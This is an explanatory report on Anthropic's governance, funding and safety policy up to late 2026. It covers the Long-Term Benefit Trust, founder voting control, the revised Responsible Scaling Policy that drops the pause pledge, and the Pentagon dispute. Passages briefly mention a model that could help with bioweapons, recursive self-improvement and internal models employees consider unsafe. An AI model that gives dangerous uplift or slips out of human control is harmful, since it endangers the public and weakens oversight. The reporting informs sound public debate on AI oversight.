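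Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October version of the prospectus, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees at that time were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Unlike Christiano, none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

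The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and that would be easier to believe if they couldn't take executive posts at Anthropic for some years after leaving the Trust.

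The biggest change is the founders' power. A single special share, owned by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. It effectively lets them choose the three directors whom the Trust doesn't elect. According to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), public shareholders generally cannot affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote". Amodei does not control the special share alone. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, and the share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

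This protects Anthropic from impatient investors better than the 2024 structure did, but it does less to protect anyone from Anthropic's founders. Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. At OpenAI in 2023, a chief executive backed by his staff defeated the board by threatening the company's future. A similar alliance at Anthropic would have a formal way to overrule the Trust. That might be useful if the trustees behaved recklessly, but it makes the Trust weakest when the founders and employees agree, which is also when an outside check would be most valuable.

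Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from some governance requirements because the Trust controls most board seats. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The Trust appointed both, which is a point in the design's favour.

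Some of the rules were hard for outsiders to check. Days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the Trust's terms. loops had asked the company to publish the trust agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable AI.

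According to its prospectus, Anthropic is "required to balance" shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. The board still decides how much each interest counts, although this duty sounds firmer than Israel's "flexibility". Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its own success. The company has started to publish an annual assessment, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report is largely a self-assessment, though it ends with a commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

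Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is unusual for a share offering. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is telling investors that its success depends on one of the developments that safety researchers worry about most.

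### Competing with richer companies

In the June 2024 interview, Amodei told TIME that he was starting to feel "a little bit awkward" about calling Anthropic an underdog. Anthropic had high single-digit billions of dollars in funding, while its competitors had between low double-digit and triple-digit billions. His answer was to "do more with less". If Anthropic's researchers could get the same results from less computing power, he said, resources would eventually go to the more innovative company.

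Amodei forecast that training costs would soon rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. TIME's interviewer put Anthropic's fundraising at around $7 billion and asked where the rest would come from. Amodei thought the company was "pretty good for the one after the next one as well". That is hard to reconcile with a $10 billion model unless revenue or greater efficiency covered the gap. He accepted that Anthropic would need to raise more, perhaps from traditional investors or large providers of computing power.

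Anthropic raised far more. Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private share sale alongside it. Its contractual commitments come to roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026, which is about ten times everything Anthropic had raised when Amodei gave the interview. The commitments cover serving customers as well as training models, so they don't give the price of a single training run.

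So Amodei was right that money would come to Anthropic, but the company has not shown that a laboratory can stay at the frontier cheaply. Colson was partly right too. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the seven buyers in the private sale, all of which received non-voting shares. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner points out that suppliers also have contracts covering when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, but he adds that this doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Anthropic now depends on big technology companies more through these contracts than through their shareholdings, and although the Trust can replace directors, it can't pay Anthropic's bills.

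### Government and concentrated power

When TIME asked about government funding, Amodei said the most powerful models might become critical to national security. He wondered whether at least some of the work should become "a national project", perhaps with democratic governments heavily involved in building the technology. He asked, "should individuals or even companies really be at the center of it" once the technology reached a certain strength, and thought this could be a serious conversation within two, three or five years.

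More than two years later, Amodei favours aviation-style rules under which the government would inspect frontier models, not build them. Anthropic's new share structure also gives seven individuals more control than they had in 2024. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra voting power. Amodei could reasonably say that, while no national project exists, control by founders is better than control by impatient shareholders. But that argument concerns who should run a company, and he had raised the possibility that no company should be in charge.

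Amodei was also worried about inequality. The interviewer mentioned Altman's view that trillionaires are acceptable if the poorest people become better off. Amodei treated raising living standards as a separate issue. He said democracy struggles when power is too concentrated, and that wealth is one form of power. He feared that the US might be heading towards an extreme similar to the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when industrialists "essentially took over government". He thought a guaranteed basic income would be better than nothing, but found it "kind of dystopian" to imagine a few people making trillions of dollars and the government handing the money out.

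Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn says may support charities and people who lose their jobs to AI.

The pledges do little to reduce the founders' power. Together the founders own roughly a tenth of the company, but their special share gives them a majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over that vote. Under the distinction Amodei drew in 2024, the pledges help to raise the floor, but the same seven people keep control of one of the world's most valuable AI companies.

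## TIME's 2026 reporting: the changed safety pledge and the Pentagon dispute

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped one of its best-known safety promises, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The same day, Amodei went to the Pentagon and told Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, that Anthropic would still not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. TIME reported the new policy in an exclusive that afternoon and covered both decisions in a cover story the following month.

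### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for a model's level.

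Under the pledge, Anthropic would test a model every time its effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. The tests had a sixfold safety buffer. For example, a model that would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute should fail the tests at 1 unit. If it narrowly passed at just under 1 unit, its next test would come at just under 4, still well below 6. If a model failed and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

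This arithmetic only helps if the tests can measure how capable a model is. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with more general requirements, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how big a buffer should be. Anthropic kept the pledge itself, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

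Anthropic dropped that commitment. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) summarises TIME's story, in which company officials described the change as giving up the policy's "central pledge". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises delays, but only in some circumstances and only for models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The table compares the promises for such a model when Anthropic can't yet show that its safeguards are good enough.

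| Anthropic's competitors | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| None is close behind | Pause | Delay while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| All those close behind or ahead have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one is going ahead without strong safeguards | Pause, except in an "extreme emergency" | No promise to delay |

The bottom row describes a race, the situation Amodei has worried about since 2022. Anthropic considered this case in 2023 and reached nearly the opposite answer, writing in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. Anthropic meant its emergency exception for cases such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version of the policy widened the exception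 to cover any developer about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. That version came out in October 2024, so only the narrow exception existed when Amodei spoke to TIME in spring 2024.

Anthropic now publishes safety goals in place of the pledge. It grades itself on them and does not treat them as hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is better than saying nothing, but it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

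### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's stated reason is a "collective action problem". If one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also writes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before a rival had forced it to, expecting that one would.

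In 2024 Amodei hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies. They largely did, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have since written related requirements into law. But the race to the top produced much less of the restraint that these policies were supposed to guarantee, and Anthropic still wasn't confident that its rivals would stop when it did.

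Anthropic (2026) lists two other disappointments. The first is that the evidence on whether models had crossed danger thresholds was ambiguous, when Anthropic had expected it to persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have come out. The second disappointment is that governments moved slowly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

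Anthropic could defend the new policy better by arguing that a conditional promise can give competitors a reason to wait that an unconditional one doesn't. With the invented scores from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if Anthropic waits no matter what, a rival scores 4 by releasing its model and 3 by waiting, so it releases. If Anthropic waits only when the rival does, the rival scores 2 by releasing and 3 by waiting, so it should wait.

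This requires each company to see what the others are doing. Anthropic promises to match its competitors only when it has "strong evidence" that all of them have good safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. So one secretive or reckless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

### Critics and defenders

Much of the anger came from people who had reasonably taken the pledge as binding. Anthropic had told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it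 broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where Yudkowsky had said in advance that the policy was empty.

The main defender of the change is Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Daniela Amodei. Writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. That may be true of his own goals, but it's hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told the British government. He also writes, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem", but Anthropic's official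 reason for the change and Dario Amodei's prisoner's dilemma both depend on its being one.

Karnofsky has a better argument about incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something about as disruptive. If declaring a model dangerous would stop the company for years, the people assessing the model will feel pressure to find that it isn't.

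This is a problem with the old policy, but Anthropic could have solved it without dropping the pledge by handing the assessment to people who don't lose anything from a pause. Under the February policy, Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, although since April the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

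Williams and Freund, who work at the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they would rather Anthropic be honest about that than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without copying the Risk Reports. They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's own proposals moved in that direction later that year.

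### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

*The Most Disruptive Company in the World*, TIME's 2026 cover story by Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, opens in February 2025, when the old pledge was still in force. Five members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they learned that a controlled trial had indicated that the unreleased Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make biological weapons. They hurried back to a hotel room and spent hours reviewing the results without settling whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release for ten days, until they were certain it was safe.

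The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's tests could stop a release, at least for a while. It was a much smaller sacrifice than withholding Claude for half a year in 2022, although TIME says the ten days felt like an eternity. The team was certain this time, but about three months later, in May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk from its next models was low, so it activated stricter safeguards.

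Development has sped up since then. By March 2026 new models were coming out weeks apart, and Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code for developing its successors. Kaplan thought fully automated AI research could be as little as a year away. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, compared the work to driving along a cliff road at 75 instead of 25. At this pace, a ten-day check is a bigger setback than it was in 2025, and a mistake is more likely to reach the next model before anyone notices it.

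### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was willing to do military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and only Anthropic's covered classified work from the start. That autumn the Pentagon asked to widen the terms to "all lawful use". Anthropic agreed to loosen many of its restrictions but kept two.

The two restrictions were narrower than they sound. Anthropic argued only that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets without a human, not that autonomous weapons were wrong. It also worried that the government could legally buy huge datasets on Americans and use AI to turn them into detailed files on people's political views, relationships and browsing. Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses wouldn't prevent this, because the purchases are already lawful. Anthropic did not object to lawful mass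 surveillance of foreigners by the same methods.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told TIME that he couldn't run a department of three million people "on exceptions that I can't imagine or fathom". He was also alarmed by a call between Anthropic and Palantir, a government contractor, after the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By Michael's account, an Anthropic executive expressed concern about the raid and asked whether the military had used Claude in it. He took this to mean that Anthropic might switch off its model during a future operation. Anthropic says it has never tried to limit military use case by case. A former Trump official close to the company told TIME that a Palantir employee had raised the subject first.

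Michael has a good point whichever account of the call is right. Elected governments, rather than a supplier's chief executive, normally decide how an army may fight, within the law. Amodei himself had asked in 2024 whether companies should be at the centre of a technology this powerful. But this is an argument for buying from a different company, and the government went much further.

Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Near the end of the talks, the two sides still disagreed about bulk data on Americans. Michael asked for Amodei to join the call, but Amodei was unavailable, and minutes later Hegseth declared the talks over. Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The administration then announced it would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the US is not known to have given an American company before.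 Hegseth said companies doing business with the government could not do business with Anthropic.

The official letter arrived on 4 March and was less drastic. Anthropic says it applies only to defence contracts. But TIME saw a second letter, to a Senate committee chair, that invoked another law that could let agencies outside the Pentagon exclude the company too. On 9 March Anthropic sued to overturn the designation, alleging retaliation for its beliefs about AI safety.

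Amodei wrote in a leaked memo to staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had supported regulation and "we haven't donated to Trump." Michael called this a "total fabrication" and said that Anthropic's position put soldiers at risk. Trump's public description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company" makes Amodei's explanation more believable, though the Pentagon could have had both motives. The cover story's only quotes from Amodei on the dispute come from this memo and another message to staff, so readers see his anger but not how he would have answered Michael's objections.

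### What the competitors did

xAI had signed a Pentagon deal that week, reportedly allowing all lawful use. OpenAI announced its own deal on the Friday evening, and Sam Altman claimed that it contained red lines similar to Anthropic's. Amodei told his staff that Altman and the Pentagon were "gaslighting" the public. TIME calls the episode exactly the race to the bottom that Amodei had feared.

That description fits the Friday better than the days that followed. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and more than a million people a day were signing up. A leading OpenAI researcher left for Anthropic, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over the contract. By Monday, Altman had conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic", and OpenAI said it had amended the terms to adopt Anthropic's red lines more clearly. Legal experts told TIME that nobody could confirm this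 without seeing the full contract. If the amendments do what OpenAI said, pressure from staff and customers led a competitor to change its terms within three days, which is how Amodei says a race to the top should work.

Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute. Investors valued it at $380 billion before the designation, and by May the estimate had more than doubled. Relations with the White House also improved enough for Amodei to attend the private dinner with Trump that Berkowitz described in September, though the dinner did not settle the lawsuit.

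Anthropic kept two promises under a direct threat from the government and dropped a third before any competitor had forced it to. This is probably partly because of what Anthropic stood to lose by keeping each one. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic's coding tool alone was bringing in $2.5 billion a year by February. Hegseth's threatened ban was far more dangerous, because it could have cut Anthropic off from suppliers that also sell to the government, and Anthropic deserves credit for holding firm. But the pledge to pause, unlike the two red lines, might have required Anthropic to stop building more powerful models.

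### Stopping together

In 2024 Amodei had expected a brief halt at most, and only if someone demonstrated that the risks were real. By September 2026 he wanted AI companies to slow down together, and had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so they could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. The complaint doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, but it helps explain why Amodei wanted a waiver before holding talks.

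Two months later, in November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

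These fears are closer to the demonstration Amodei had in mind than anything available in 2024, though outsiders can't check them while the models remain internal. If OpenAI has models as worrying as Anthropic's, Anthropic can't easily claim a significant lead. If OpenAI's safeguards are also inadequate, Anthropic has no obligation to match them. In that case, the revised policy doesn't require a delay and leaves Anthropic to decide whether to pause.
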